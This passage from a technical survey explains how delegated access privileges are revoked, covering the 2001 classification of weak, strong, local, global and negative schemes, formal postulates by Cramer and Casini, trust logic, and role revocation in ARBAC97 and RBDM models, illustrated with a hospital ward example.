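| Weak local delete | Deletes B's grant to D, and replaces D's grants to E and F with grants from B | All four, but D cannot grant | D changes post but still does some work for C |
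| Weak global delete | Deletes B's grant to D and every grant below D | D, who cannot grant | B no longer trusts D, but leaves C to make its own judgement |
| Strong local delete | Deletes both grants to D, and replaces D's grants to E and F with grants from B | E, F and G | D leaves the department and D's team carries on |
| Strong global delete | Deletes both grants to D and every grant below D | None | D has abused the privilege, and B also distrusts the people D chose |
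| Weak local negative | Adds a denial and inactivates what the weak local delete removes; B makes new grants to E and F | All four, but D cannot grant | Someone else runs D's project for a month |
| Weak global negative | Adds a denial and inactivates what the weak global delete removes | D, who cannot grant | B pauses a project that D staffed |
| Strong local negative | Adds denials and inactivates what the strong local delete removes; B makes new grants to E and F | E, F and G | D goes on leave and should have no access meanwhile |
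| Strong global negative | Adds denials and inactivates what the strong global delete removes | None | B is investigating D and may want to restore everything |

*Dynamics in Delegation and Revocation Schemes* (Aucher, Barker and colleagues, 2011) recommends the weak global delete when the revoker has lost trust in the target, and so in anyone the target trusted, but still trusts the target's other grantors to decide for themselves. The usual example for local revocation is a change of post, and the usual example for global revocation is an abuse of trust. The remaining entries apply the same reasoning to the other combinations.

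### How local schemes keep the target's grantees connected

After B's revocation, D can still read the table through C but can no longer grant anything. D's grants to E and F now violate the connectivity property. If the system simply deleted them, E would lose the right that supports its grant to G, and the revocation would spread down the graph as a global one does. A weak local delete stops this at D in four steps:

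1. Delete the revoker's grant to the target.
2. If the target has lost a permission, delete every grant the target is no longer entitled to make.
3. If the target still holds a weaker permission, replace each deleted grant with the strongest version the target can still make.
4. For each grant deleted in step 2, issue the same grant from the revoker to the same recipient.

In the example graph, step 3 does nothing, because D is left with plain access and cannot make grants. Step 4 gives E and F their privileges from B. E's grant to G never loses its support, so the system does not change it.

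Step 4 as worded issues a new grant even to someone who already has the privilege from another source. The formal versions, which are the logical specification by Cramer and colleagues and the program by Aucher and colleagues, issue a new grant only if the recipient would otherwise be left without one. Suppose A had also granted the privilege to E directly. Under the numbered steps, E ends up with grants from both A and B, and keeps access if A later revokes its grant. Under the formal versions, E has only A's grant and would lose access.

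Instead of step 4, a global delete repeats step 2 and the replacement in step 3 for each user who loses a permission along the way.

### How strong schemes reach other people's grants

After the first step, a strong local delete also removes grants of the privilege to the target by other users who are not independent of the revoker. C is independent of B if at least one chain of grants from the root to C avoids B. In the worked graph, C's only chain passes through B, so the system deletes C's grant to D. A strong global delete applies the same test to users further down as they lose permissions.

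Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, trace the effect of a strong global negative through a similar graph of five users. B has granted a privilege to C and D, C has granted it to D, and D has granted it to E. When B denies D the privilege, B's grant to D becomes inactive. C's grant to D also becomes inactive, because every chain to C runs through B. D then has no active grant from anyone, so D's grant to E becomes inactive too.

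System R let users revoke only their own grants, whereas a strong revocation lets B remove a grant that C made to D. The justification is that B could already remove that grant by revoking C's privilege with a cascade and then giving the privilege back to C. But the cascade would also remove every other grant C had made, while a strong revocation leaves those in place.

A strong delete may not last, because C still holds the privilege with the grant option and can grant it to D again at once. To prevent this, B needs either C's cooperation or a denial that overrides C's grants.

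Strong revocation also leaves grants from independent grantors in place. In the original eight-grant example, C received the privilege from A, so C is independent of B. If B revokes from D, a strong delete therefore has the same result as a weak one. D keeps the privilege and the grant option through C, and nobody loses access. Every chain begins with the owner, A, so nobody is independent of A, and a strong delete by A would remove the grants to D from both B and C. The schemes are defined as revoking a grant from the revoker to the target, so, taken literally, A would first have to grant D the privilege directly.

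### When grants override denials, and the reverse

Hagström and colleagues considered letting either grants or denials take precedence when the two conflict. If grants take precedence, B's denial of D directly inactivates only B's own grant. Cramer and colleagues explain that a strong negative revocation may then have to record several denials to inactivate C's grant as well.

Under this policy a denial also loses its main purpose, because if somebody later grants D the privilege, the new grant takes effect. Cramer and colleagues conclude that the only remaining reason to use a negative scheme is to suspend somebody temporarily.

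If denials take precedence, a single denial blocks every grant to D, whoever made the grant, so weak and strong negatives have the same effect. In the worked graph, D loses access under all four negative schemes, and E, F and G keep it under the two local ones. The four deletes record no denials, so they still differ from one another, and the eight schemes have six distinct effects. Cramer and Casini count only four under this policy because they class every revocation in it as strong, which is more accurate for the negatives than for the deletes.

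The policy matters most when the target has an independent grantor. In the original eight-grant example, if grants take precedence, none of the eight schemes lets B take the privilege away from D or from anyone D granted it to. If denials take precedence, B can remove D alone with a local negative, or D, E, F and G with a global one. This lets B override C, even though C's authority does not come from B. An organization should let grants take precedence if it wants C's decisions to stand, and denials if it needs any authorized person to be able to lock out a suspect.

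The 2001 framework did not define how to lift a denial. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) added an operation for this. After a weak global negative revocation, the system only has to delete the denial. The other three negative schemes also create extra entries, such as B's new grants to E and F, which must be deleted too, so the system labels each one with the denial it belongs to. Without the labels, E would hold the privilege from both B and D once the denial against D was lifted, and a later global revocation of D's privilege would not reach E.

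### Where the database mechanisms fit

Most of the earlier mechanisms correspond to one of the eight schemes, though seldom exactly.

| Mechanism | Closest scheme | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| System R's cascade | Weak global delete | A remaining grant must be earlier than the grants it supports |
| CASCADE in SQL-92 | Weak global delete | Also removes dependent views and constraints |
| Non-cascading revocation (Bertino and colleagues) | Weak local delete | Restates grants that the target could still make |
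| Denials (Bertino and colleagues) | Local negative, with denials taking precedence | Leaves the target's earlier grants in the target's name |
| DENY with CASCADE in SQL Server | Global negative, with denials taking precedence | Also blocks recipients who have an independent source |

The original eight-grant example shows the first difference. When B revokes from D, E and G lose access under System R's cascade, but nobody does under a weak global delete. The classification doesn't capture this distinction, so two systems can both offer weak global deletes but differ in who loses access.

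The non-cascading operation differs from the weak local delete in who controls the surviving grants. In the same example, Bertino and colleagues' operation makes B the grantor of E's privilege, so D can no longer withdraw it. A weak local delete leaves D as the grantor, because D is still entitled to grant the privilege on C's authority.

None of these mechanisms is a strong delete. RESTRICT does not fit the classification, because it sets a condition for carrying out a revocation and leaves the graph unchanged if that condition fails.

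### Certificates and logical versions

*Revocation schemes for delegated authorities* (Firozabadi and Sergot, 2002) applies the three dimensions to a system in which people create permissions and delegate authority by issuing certificates. Propagation was straightforward to specify, but resilience did not apply, probably because a certificate in this system can grant a permission or an authority but cannot deny one. *Revocation in the privilege calculus* extends the same framework with a logic program that works out which privileges a set of certificates and revocations creates or destroys. It can also express dominance, but this raised further questions that the paper leaves for later.

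*Delegation Management Modeling in a Security Policy based Environment* (2013) leaves out resilience for a similar reason, since delegation in its model covers only positive permissions. It adds other distinctions, including whether the original delegation shared a permission or transferred it outright, and whether a revocation affects one recipient or all recipients of a delegation, which results in sixteen schemes. Resilience seems to be the dimension most closely tied to databases with denials, while the question of who else loses access arises wherever people can delegate.

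Aucher and colleagues turned the schemes into short programs in a logic that describes how facts change. Each program adds or removes individual grants, and a formula can express a question such as whether E still has access after B performs a strong local delete on D. Any such formula translates into ordinary propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", so existing theorem provers can answer it. Aucher and colleagues use a simpler set of permissions, with no separate right to issue denials, and assume that denials take precedence. They also state a theorem that each of their programs preserves the connectivity property.

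They point out that large distributed systems may not be able to guarantee this property in advance. No single record holds all the grants, so their logic also lets the party checking a request determine whether a chain of grants leads from the root to the requester.

Aucher and colleagues then added trust between individual users. Suppose B revokes a privilege from D, who has granted it to E and F, and none of the three has another source for it. If B trusts D and E but not F, the program gives E a new grant from B and lets F lose access. None of the eight schemes can distinguish between D's grantees in this way. But this requires B to have an opinion of every recipient, and B may not have one about someone far down a long chain.

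Cramer and colleagues wrote their formal specification for a reasoning system called IDP and used it to help users choose a scheme. A user describes the outcome, for example that D should lose access and E should keep it, and IDP finds the actions that produce it. In the worked graph, with grants taking precedence, these would be B's strong local delete and strong local negative. The user doesn't need to know the schemes' names or give a reason for the revocation.

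They also used IDP to test whether a delegation or revocation could ever break the connectivity property. The specification was too complex for an automated theorem prover to find a general proof, so they checked systems of limited size and found no violation with up to eight users. They argue that design errors tend to show up in small systems. But connectivity is only one requirement, and formal study of the 2001 definitions also showed that they sometimes conflict with the classification's stated aims.

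## Flaws in the classification and proposed repairs

The 2001 schemes sometimes revoke access that people should keep, and sometimes fail to revoke access they should lose. Cramer and Casini collected cases of both errors, stated four general requirements, which they call postulates, and designed new revocation rules to satisfy all four.

### A grant made just before a revocation

Suppose A, who owns a table, has granted a privilege to B and C. B is about to grant it to C as well, and A is about to revoke B's privilege with a strong global delete. C keeps the privilege if A acts first but loses it if B does.

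The loss comes from the step that makes the scheme strong. When A revokes the grant to B, the system also deletes B's grant to C, because B may no longer make it. In the formal specification by Cramer and colleagues, deleting one grant to C triggers a check on C's other grantors, and the system deletes the grants of any who are not independent of the revoker. C's other grantor is A, who is the revoker and therefore not independent, so the system deletes A's own grant to C, even though it had nothing to do with B.

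With a weak global delete, C would keep the privilege in either order. A strong one should give the same result, because the two should differ only in how they treat other people's grants to B, and only A has granted B anything. According to Ambrossio (2017), in *Non-Monotonic Logics for Access Control*, Hagström and colleagues gave no reason for the difference. Distrust of anybody B chose would not explain it, because C should then lose the privilege even if B's command arrives a moment too late, and because A chose C too.

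### A local denial that preserves too much

Suppose A grants the privilege to B, B grants it to C, and C grants it to D. B plans a weak global delete against C, and A plans a strong local negative against C. If B acts first, C and D both lose the privilege, leaving no grant to D for A's denial to preserve. If A acts first, the local scheme gives D a new grant from A, so only C loses the privilege. D then keeps it even after B's deletion.

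D has a grant from A only because B's grant to C existed when A issued the denial. Deleting B's grant therefore leaves a trace of it, although Hagström and colleagues held that a delete leaves none. A wanted to keep C out, and may not have meant to protect D from B's decision.

### Revocations that outlast their author's authority

A strong delete can also remain in effect after the user who issued it has lost all authority. Suppose A grants the privilege to B and gives C the right to carry out strong revocations. C uses a strong global delete on B, which erases A's grant. If A later decides that C cannot be trusted with this right and withdraws it, B still has no access until somebody notices and grants the privilege again.

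If C had denied B the privilege instead, A's grant would still be in the record. But the 2001 definitions do not let a denial become inactive, so the result depends on how A withdraws C's right. When denials take precedence, a negative revocation leaves C's denial in force, and B still has no access. A delete removes C's denial as well, so B regains access, even though Hagström and colleagues wanted to prevent revocations from giving anyone more access.

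A revocation that is both weak and resilient is contradictory. A resilient revocation should block new grants from other people, but a weak one should leave other people's grants alone. A weak resilient revocation could therefore block only new grants from the revoker, who can choose not to make any.

Hagström and colleagues justified weak negatives as a way to suspend someone temporarily. Ambrossio's version of the framework uses an ordinary delete for this. The delete removes the revoker's grant to the target but keeps the target's own grants on record as inactive. If the revoker grants the privilege again, the target's grants become active again. Under the 2001 definitions, as in SQL, a new grant to the target does not restore any grants further down the chain.

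### Denials that fail in combination

In the eight-grant example, A granted the privilege to B and C, both of them granted it to D, and D granted it to E. Suppose B and C each issue a strong global negative against E. Cramer and colleagues use this pattern to show that, if grants take precedence, E keeps access under the 2001 definitions even though every chain to E passes through someone who has denied E the privilege. B's denial would block D's grant to E only if D depended on B, but another chain reaches D through C. C's denial fails for the same reason, because a chain reaches D through B.

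*A Logic of Trust for Reasoning about Delegation and Revocation* (2015) introduced a safer rule. A user has access only if there is a chain from the owner to that user in which no one has denied the privilege to a later member. Both of E's chains fail this test, so E loses access.

The safer rule makes it harder to check a user's access. Under the 2001 definitions, the check takes time that grows at most with the square of the number of users. Cramer and colleagues proved that the check is NP-complete under the safer rule, so no known method is fast in every case.

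Their proof encodes the standard logic problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause offers three alternatives, such as "x, or not y, or z". In the matching grant graph, a chain must pass through one of two users for each variable, representing true and false, and then through one of three users for each clause, one for each alternative. The user for "x is true" denies the privilege to every clause user representing "not x", and the user for "x is false" denies it to those representing "x". A chain without such denials exists exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause.

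Real organizations can avoid most of the difficulty. If the system limits chains to a fixed length *m*, the time for *n* users grows at most in proportion to *n*ᵐ. If each user has one direct superior and can receive grants only from that person, the system has only one chain to check. Otherwise, Cramer and colleagues suggest treating other people's denials as emergency measures, which the owner soon lifts or replaces with an owner's denial. A denial from the owner is easy to process because it blocks its target on every chain.

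### The four postulates

Correcting each case separately might leave similar errors elsewhere. Cramer and Casini therefore borrowed a method from social choice theory, where researchers judge voting rules by the general properties they satisfy.

They treat a set of revocation rules as a function F. Its input is a history Π, a sequence of grants and revocations, and its output F(Π) is the set of users who have access at the end. The symbol ⊕ joins histories. In the action revoke(i, j, π, d, p, r), user i revokes permission π from user j with dominance d, propagation p and resilience r. The value of p is L (local) or G (global), and the value of r is N (non-resilient) or R (resilient). The permission π can be access, the right to grant, or the right to make strong revocations, which they call S.

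Locality means that a local revocation changes nobody's access except the target's. Adding j to both sides leaves the target out of the comparison:

F(Π ⊕ ⟨revoke(i, j, π, d, L, r)⟩) ∪ {j} = F(Π) ∪ {j}

Resilience Indifference means that resilient and non-resilient revocations have the same immediate effect, because they should differ only when someone makes a later grant. If *a* is a non-resilient revocation and *a′* is an otherwise identical resilient one, then:

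F(Π ⊕ ⟨a⟩) = F(Π ⊕ ⟨a′⟩)

Access from Revocation means that a revocation *a* gives nobody new access, unless it withdraws permission S:

F(Π ⊕ ⟨a⟩) ⊆ F(Π)

The exception allows B to regain access when A withdraws C's right to carry out strong revocations.

Timing Indifference means that swapping two neighbouring actions makes no difference, even after further actions:

F(Π₁ ⊕ ⟨a₁, a₂⟩ ⊕ Π₂) = F(Π₁ ⊕ ⟨a₂, a₁⟩ ⊕ Π₂)

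This postulate has two exceptions. If either action is a local revocation, the order may matter when the target of that revocation performs the other action, because a local revocation preserves only the grants its target has already made. If either action is a non-resilient revocation, the order may matter when the other action has the same target, because a later grant should override the revocation.

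Taken literally, the exception for non-resilient revocations also excludes Cramer and Casini's own example of the local denial, because B's delete and A's denial both target C. The postulate would cover the example if A deleted its grant to B, instead of B deleting its grant to C, because the two revocations would then have different targets. D's access under the 2001 rules would still depend on which revocation came first.

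The order of two grants must never matter, so the postulate favours the path rule over System R's time-ordered support.

Timing Indifference also conflicts with System R's refusal of premature grants. If B tries to grant a privilege a moment before receiving it from A, it requires the recipient to gain access once A grants the privilege to B. Cramer and Casini's rules record B's premature grant and leave it inactive until B has the authority to make it. Giving B a privilege could therefore also activate a grant that B attempted months earlier.

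The table shows Cramer and Casini's results for the earlier frameworks and their own.

| Framework | Locality | Resilience Indifference | Access from Revocation | Timing Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, grants take precedence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2001, denials take precedence | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for global revocations |
| Cramer and Casini | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

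When denials take precedence, the 2001 framework fails Resilience Indifference because A's withdrawal of C's right to issue denials has different effects depending on whether A uses a delete or a negative. The 2015 framework fails Timing Indifference for local revocations because, like the 2001 framework, it preserves the target's grants by reissuing them in the revoker's name.

### Ten actions, shields and bridges

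The 2015 framework replaced the system-wide choice between grant and denial precedence with three levels of dominance, so that users choose a level for each revocation. Cramer and Casini kept those levels but excluded weak resilient revocations, which leaves ten actions.

| Dominance | Whose grants to the target it overrides | Non-resilient | Resilient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | The revoker's | Local or global | – |
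| Predecessor | Also those of grantors who depend on the revoker | Local or global | Local or global |
| Strong | Everyone's | Local or global | Local or global |

The predecessor level corresponds to "strong" in the 2001 framework when grants take precedence. The new strong level lets a user override entirely independent grantors, so it requires permission S.

Weak revocations delete the revoker's own grant. All other revocations add a denial, which makes grants inactive but leaves them in the record. A denial can also become inactive if its issuer loses the authority behind it. Suppose C's denial has made A's grant to B inactive. If A then withdraws C's permission S with a global revocation, C's denial becomes inactive and A's grant to B takes effect again.

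Later grants must override a non-resilient denial, so the system has to distinguish them from earlier grants. The 2015 framework put a timestamp on every grant and denial. Cramer and Casini instead record a "shield", which pairs a grant with an earlier non-resilient denial that the grant should override.

Suppose B has permission S in the eight-grant example and carries out a strong global non-resilient revocation of D's privilege. D, E, F and G all lose access. If C then repeats its grant to D, the system adds a shield between that grant and B's denial. D regains access, and so do E, F and G, because D's grants were inactive but still in the record. If B's denial had been resilient, C's new grant would have had no effect.

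As printed, the rule for repeated grants creates shields only against strong denials, although the definition of a shield also covers predecessor denials. An implementation would need to create shields against both.

Local revocations use "bridges". A bridge is an extra point in the grant graph that takes the target's place in chains to other people but cannot issue commands. If B carries out a strong local resilient revocation of D's privilege, the system takes three steps:

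1. Copy every grant and denial that D has issued, with the bridge as issuer.
2. Copy every grant and denial that others have issued to D, with the bridge as recipient.
3. Add B's denial against D.

D loses access, but chains from B and C still reach E and F through the bridge, and reach G through E. The bridge works only while B's denial is active. Later grants to D and global denials against D also apply to the bridge, so D's grantees keep or lose access as they would have without the local revocation.

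Under Bertino and colleagues' non-cascading revocation, B would have become the recorded grantor of E's privilege. With a bridge, E's access still depends on the people who authorized D, and B is not responsible for D's choice. A bridge also preserves denials, so A could withdraw C's permission S locally if C's past revocations still seemed sound. However, no one can delete the bridge's grant to E with an ordinary weak revocation, because only a grant's issuer can do that. Someone would have to issue a denial against E.

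The technical report proves that the final framework satisfies all four postulates. For Locality, it shows that every chain through the target before the revocation has a counterpart through the bridge afterwards, and vice versa. It argues the other three postulates more briefly. Cramer and Casini's conference paper states the theorem without the proof.

The published rules do not fully specify weak deletes once the graph contains bridges. The steps for a local revocation end by adding a denial, but a weak revocation has no denial to add, and the proof of Locality does not treat this case separately. Deleting a grant to someone must also delete its copy to that person's bridge, but the rules omit this step. Without it, the trace problem returns, because D would keep access through the bridge after B deleted its grant to C. Both omissions look repairable, but the proof does not establish exactly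 what an implementation should do.

### A logic of reasons for revoking

Marcos Cramer, Diego Ambrossio and Pieter Van Hertum had taken a more ambitious approach in their 2015 paper, developing Trust Delegation Logic to derive who should have access from people's reasons for granting and revoking it. Ambrossio's thesis describes the logic in full.

In this logic, a grant is a public announcement of trust. If A trusts B to judge who else deserves the privilege, and B announces trust in C, then A implicitly trusts C. A user has access if the owner trusts that user, directly or through such a chain. Distrust is different from a lack of trust, and it can be weak or strong. A trusted person can override weak distrust, but not strong distrust, by later vouching for the user.

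Ambrossio matches these attitudes to revocations in four scenarios:

| What A has learned | A's attitude to the target | A's attitude to the target's earlier grants | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target leaked information | Strong distrust | Strong distrust | Global resilient |
| The target is leaving for a rival company but never misused the privilege | Strong distrust | Trust | Local resilient |
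| A rumour says that the target took a bribe | Weak distrust | Weak distrust | Global non-resilient |
| A no longer remembers who the target is | Neither trust nor distrust | Neither trust nor distrust | Weak global delete |

In the first three scenarios, A uses a predecessor revocation and, if A has permission S, also a strong revocation. A non-resilient revocation can be useful even when A is worried, as in the rumour scenario, because a colleague who knows that the rumour is false can restore access without waiting for A.

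The two attitudes, one to a user now and one to that user's earlier grants, can each take four relevant levels, which gives sixteen combinations. The attitude to the earlier grants cannot be worse than the attitude to the user, so someone who trusts a user now must also trust that user's earlier grants. This leaves ten combinations, and Ambrossio assigns a grant or one or more revocations to each.

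The main theorem is that, for every permitted history, a user has access in the 2015 grant graph exactly when the logic derives that access from the corresponding announcements. Ambrossio only sketches the proof.

"Permitted" excludes loops in which a revocation would remove the authority it depends on. Suppose A gives permission S to B, B passes it to C, and C passes it to D, who uses it to revoke B's permission. If the revocation takes effect, D loses the authority to make it, but if it doesn't, D still has that authority and the revocation should take effect. Ambrossio forbids such loops. Cramer and Casini allow them but treat the undecided grants as inactive, so the users directly affected have no access until someone resolves the loop.

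Both frameworks interpret their definitions using the well-founded semantics, which handles definitions that depend on each other and can leave a statement undecided. *Distributed Autoepistemic Logic* (2023) argues that this semantics suits access control particularly well and uses a related logic to model the strongest of the 2001 schemes.

Because the theorem determines the outcome of every permitted history, it can reveal errors that the four postulates miss. For example, the 2001 framework fails the theorem's test when B and C both deny E the privilege, but none of the postulates rules out that result. However, the theorem is only as convincing as the logic behind it. That logic has separate operators for belief, strong belief, reasons for belief and announcements, and a second kind of negation for statements that cannot be proved. An administrator could hardly check whether all its axioms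 describe trust correctly. The 2015 framework passed the theorem's test but still had the trace problem, which Cramer and Casini found with a much simpler requirement.

The four postulates are useful for checking a reasonable design but are not enough to produce one. A system that always gives everyone access satisfies all four, and so does one that always gives access only to the owner. No postulate requires a grant to give access or a revocation to remove it, and none distinguishes weak, predecessor and strong revocations.

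Cramer and Casini did not intend their four postulates to determine a single framework. They proposed looking for more postulates and for proofs that only one framework satisfies the longer list. The case of B, C and E suggests one possible addition, that a user should have no access if every chain to that user includes someone whose resilient denial against the user is still active.

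## Revocation of roles and of delegated roles

The rules so far apply mainly to single privileges, but organizations also grant and revoke whole roles. An administrator can assign a user to a role, or an existing member can delegate the role to someone else. In *A Rule-Based Framework for Role-Based Delegation and Revocation*, Zhang, Ahn and Chu (2003) distinguish the two by whether the person granting the role is a security officer acting in an administrative role or a member acting in an ordinary one.

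Administrators assign roles on the organization's behalf, so an assignment can still be appropriate after the administrator has left. A member usually delegates a role to get their own work done, and that reason may disappear when the member leaves the role. The main models of role revocation mostly follow this distinction, though they leave some cases undecided.

A hospital's cardiac ward can serve as the example for all of them. It uses six roles, listed here from most junior to most senior.

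| Role | Privilege it adds | Directly senior to |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical staff | Using the hospital's record system | – |
| Ward staff | Reading the charts of the ward's patients | Clinical staff |
| Prescriber | Ordering drugs | Ward staff |
| Discharge planner | Sending patients home | Ward staff |
| Ward lead | Changing the ward's rota | Prescriber and discharge planner |
| Medical director | Approving the budget | Ward lead |

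Members of a role also have the privileges of every role below it, so a ward lead can order drugs. An explicit member of a role is on its membership list. An implicit member has the role's privileges only through a more senior role. Amir and Eve are ward leads, Beth is a prescriber, Carl is both a prescriber and a discharge planner, and Farah is the medical director. Dana works on another ward and belongs to the clinical staff. Ruth is the ward's administrator.

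### Role ranges and strong revocation in ARBAC97

ARBAC97 is a model for administering roles by means of other roles. Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer (1999), in *The ARBAC97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Roles*, wanted large organizations to be able to spread this work among many administrators without giving each of them complete control over a role. One rule determines who may add members, and another determines who may remove them:

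can_revoke ⊆ AR × 2ᴿ

Here AR is the set of administrative roles, and 2ᴿ is the collection of all sets of ordinary roles. If can_revoke contains the pair (x, Y), a member of administrative role x, or of an administrative role senior to x, may remove users from any role in Y.

Administrators describe Y as a range in the hierarchy. A square bracket includes the role at that end, and a round bracket excludes it. The ranges below are adapted from Sandhu and colleagues' engineering department example.

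| Administrative role | Range | Roles it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ward administrator | [ward staff, ward lead) | Ward staff, prescriber, discharge planner |
| Department administrator | (clinical staff, medical director) | Those three and ward lead |
| Chief administrator | [clinical staff, medical director] | All six |

If the department opens a second ward whose roles also lie between clinical staff and medical director, the department administrator's range covers those roles without any change to the rule.

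An ordinary revocation in ARBAC97 is weak, meaning it affects only explicit membership in the role the administrator names. Suppose Beth is an explicit member of both ward staff and prescriber, and Ruth weakly revokes Beth's membership in ward staff. Beth can still read the charts, because prescribers inherit that privilege. If Beth had been only an implicit member of ward staff, Ruth's command would have done nothing.

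A strong revocation also removes the user from every role senior to the named one. It consists of a series of weak revocations, and by default it takes effect only if the administrator has authority for all of them. The table shows what happens if Ruth, who has no other administrative role, strongly revokes each person's membership of ward staff.

| User | Senior roles held | Result |
|---|---|---|
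| Beth | Prescriber | Loses ward staff and prescriber |
| Carl | Prescriber and discharge planner | Loses all three roles |
| Amir | Ward lead | No effect |
| Farah | Medical director | No effect |

The department administrator could remove Amir, but only the chief administrator could remove Farah. Sandhu and colleagues also allow a version that carries out the revocations within the administrator's range and skips the rest. Under that version, Amir would remain a ward lead and so keep every privilege Ruth was trying to withdraw.

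In the 2001 classification, a strong revocation overrides grants that other people have made to the target, while in ARBAC97 it removes the target's access through senior roles. Both are meant to stop the target from keeping the privilege by another route, so the two meanings are easy to confuse.

Removing someone from a senior role can also remove them from junior roles. If Ruth revokes Beth's membership of the prescriber role, Beth also loses the ward staff role, unless she is an explicit member of it or still holds another role above it. If Carl were removed from the prescriber role, he would keep the ward staff role because he is also a discharge planner.

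When an administrator withdraws a privilege from a role instead of a user, strong revocation also removes it from the roles below that one in the hierarchy. Suppose the hospital has given both the ward lead and prescriber roles the privilege to order drugs. If an administrator removes it only from ward lead, ward leads can still order drugs because they inherit the privilege from prescriber. Strong revocation removes it from both roles, so prescribers can no longer order drugs either.

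### What a departing administrator leaves behind

Removing an administrator does not undo the assignments that administrator made. If Ruth made Beth a prescriber and the hospital then moves Ruth to another job, Beth remains a prescriber. Sandhu and colleagues argue that Ruth assigned the role because Beth's work required it, and Beth's work has not changed. Any roles Ruth revoked stay revoked for the same reason.

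The right to revoke an assignment also doesn't depend on who made it. If Ruth and a second administrator have both assigned Beth to the same role, either of them, or Ruth's successor, can end her membership alone. ARBAC97 records only that Beth belongs to the role, so it has no grant graph of administrators' decisions and no need for timestamps or cascades.

This rule works well when someone changes post, but less well if the hospital dismisses Ruth for giving roles to accomplices. The membership list does not show whom she added, so someone has to find them in a separate log or review everyone who holds one of the ward's roles.

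A user may also stop meeting the conditions for a role after being assigned to it. ARBAC97 lets an organization set a prerequisite for joining a role, for example that only clinical staff may become prescribers. The system checks this prerequisite only when Ruth assigns Beth the role, so Beth remains a prescriber even if the chief administrator later weakly revokes her membership of clinical staff.

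Sandhu and colleagues treat this as a choice for the organization. Strong revocation from clinical staff would remove Beth from all the roles above it at once. With weak revocation, she would leave gradually, as each ward's administrator removed her from that ward's roles. In the meantime, other administrators could still give her new roles, because her prescriber role makes her an implicit member of clinical staff and so she meets the prerequisite.

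To prevent this, the hospital can create a role called "frozen" and require in every assignment rule that the user not belong to that role. Putting Beth in the frozen role blocks new assignments but leaves her existing roles alone. If the chief administrator also wants those roles to end, he or she can perform a strong revocation and then freeze Beth, which has much the same effect as a resilient revocation in the 2001 classification.

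Sandhu and colleagues considered adding prerequisites to can_revoke as well, but left them out because their usefulness was unclear. A prerequisite could have let the cardiac ward remove a doctor from a role in surgery once the doctor had joined cardiology, for example if surgery was still taking up too much of the doctor's time. But if surgery had the reverse rule, each department could have removed the doctor from the other's roles, and the outcome would have depended on who acted first.

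### One-step delegation in RBDM0

Suppose Amir is going on holiday and wants Beth to act as ward lead. Under ARBAC97 he would have to ask an administrator to assign her to the role. In 2000, Barka and Sandhu proposed in *A Role-Based Delegation Model and Some Extensions* that users should be able to delegate their roles themselves. They called their basic model RBDM0, for role-based delegation model zero.

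RBDM0 uses flat roles, which have no hierarchy between them. An administrator assigns each role's original members, who can delegate the role to others, called delegated members. Nobody can be both in the same role. A rule called can-delegate lists pairs of roles. For example, if it contains the pair (ward lead, prescriber), any original member of ward lead may delegate that role to any original member of prescriber.

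Beth then receives every privilege of the role, because RBDM0 does not allow Amir to delegate only some of them. She cannot delegate the role to anyone else, so a revocation never has to cascade.

The delegating member chooses a duration for every delegation. Barka's doctoral thesis, *Framework for Role-Based Delegation Models* (2002), gives the example of a delegation that starts at 13:00 on 2 October and lasts 24 hours. When the time runs out, the system removes the delegated member automatically. Expiry works even if everyone has forgotten about the delegation, but the delegating member has to guess how long the work will take. Beth loses the role halfway through a shift if Amir chooses too short a time, and keeps it after he returns if he chooses too long a time.

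Expiry also doesn't stop a delegated member from misusing the role before the delegation ends. RBDM0 therefore lets any original member revoke the delegation at any time, whoever made it. If Beth starts ordering drugs for friends, Eve can remove her without waiting for Amir. Barka and Sandhu call this grant-independent revocation. Original members may quarrel over it, since Eve can also remove Beth when Amir thinks Beth is doing a good job.

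RBDM0 records one duration for each delegated member of a role. If Amir delegates the ward lead role to Beth for a week and Eve delegates it to her for a month, the system can store only one of the two durations, and the model has no rule for choosing between them. System R had a similar problem with repeated grants.

### When the delegating member loses the role

If an administrator removes Amir from the ward lead role while Beth is standing in for him, no rule in RBDM0 removes Beth as well. The model's definitions do not record who delegated the role to her, and Barka and Sandhu regarded not having to track this as an advantage of expiry. They raise the question only as a complication of a possible extension in which the delegating member alone could revoke.

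As defined, RBDM0 leaves Beth in the role until her delegation expires or another original member, such as Eve, removes her. If Amir had been the only ward lead, no original member would remain, and an administrator would have to act outside the model to remove her before then.

The same two researchers gave a definite answer in a companion paper. Barka and Sandhu, in *Framework for Role-Based Delegation Models*, describe cascading revocation with an example that allows a second step. Suppose Amir delegates ward lead to Beth, and Beth delegates it to Carl. There are three ways for Carl to lose it without anyone revoking it from him directly:

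- Amir revokes it from Beth.
- Amir himself loses the role, in which case Beth loses it too.
- Beth loses her own role as a prescriber, which made her eligible for the delegation, and so loses ward lead.

The last case is the opposite of how ARBAC97 treats prerequisites, which it checks only when a role is assigned. Revoking Carl's access makes sense if Beth has lost her licence to prescribe, but less sense if an administrator has moved her from prescriber to discharge planner, since that change has nothing to do with Carl.

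The companion paper also separates the power to revoke a role from the power to use it. In some temporary delegations, Amir would give up the ward lead's privileges while Beth held them, but he could still take the role back from her. In a permanent delegation, Amir would lose the role to Beth, and only a security officer could remove her from it.

Barka and Sandhu's *Role-Based Delegation Model/ Hierarchical Roles (RBDM1)* later extended the model to hierarchies and reversed the earlier rule about who may revoke. Only the member who delegated a role can take it back, which Barka and Sandhu call grant-dependent revocation. Farah, a medical director, is senior to a ward lead but cannot remove Beth from that role, because Farah did not delegate it.

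Under RBDM1, if a security officer removes Amir from the ward lead role, Beth automatically loses that role and the junior roles she received with it. She remains a prescriber because an administrator gave her that role.

If Amir and Eve have both delegated ward lead to Beth, she keeps it until both revoke it, just as a System R user keeps a privilege that also came from an independent source. Barka and Sandhu make an exception if Eve had received her own membership from Amir. His revocation then also cancels Eve's delegation to Beth, which amounts to a strong revocation in the 2001 classification. This exception seems inconsistent with the rest of RBDM1, which allows only one step of delegation, so Eve could not have delegated a role that she held only by delegation.

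### Chains and trees in RDM2000

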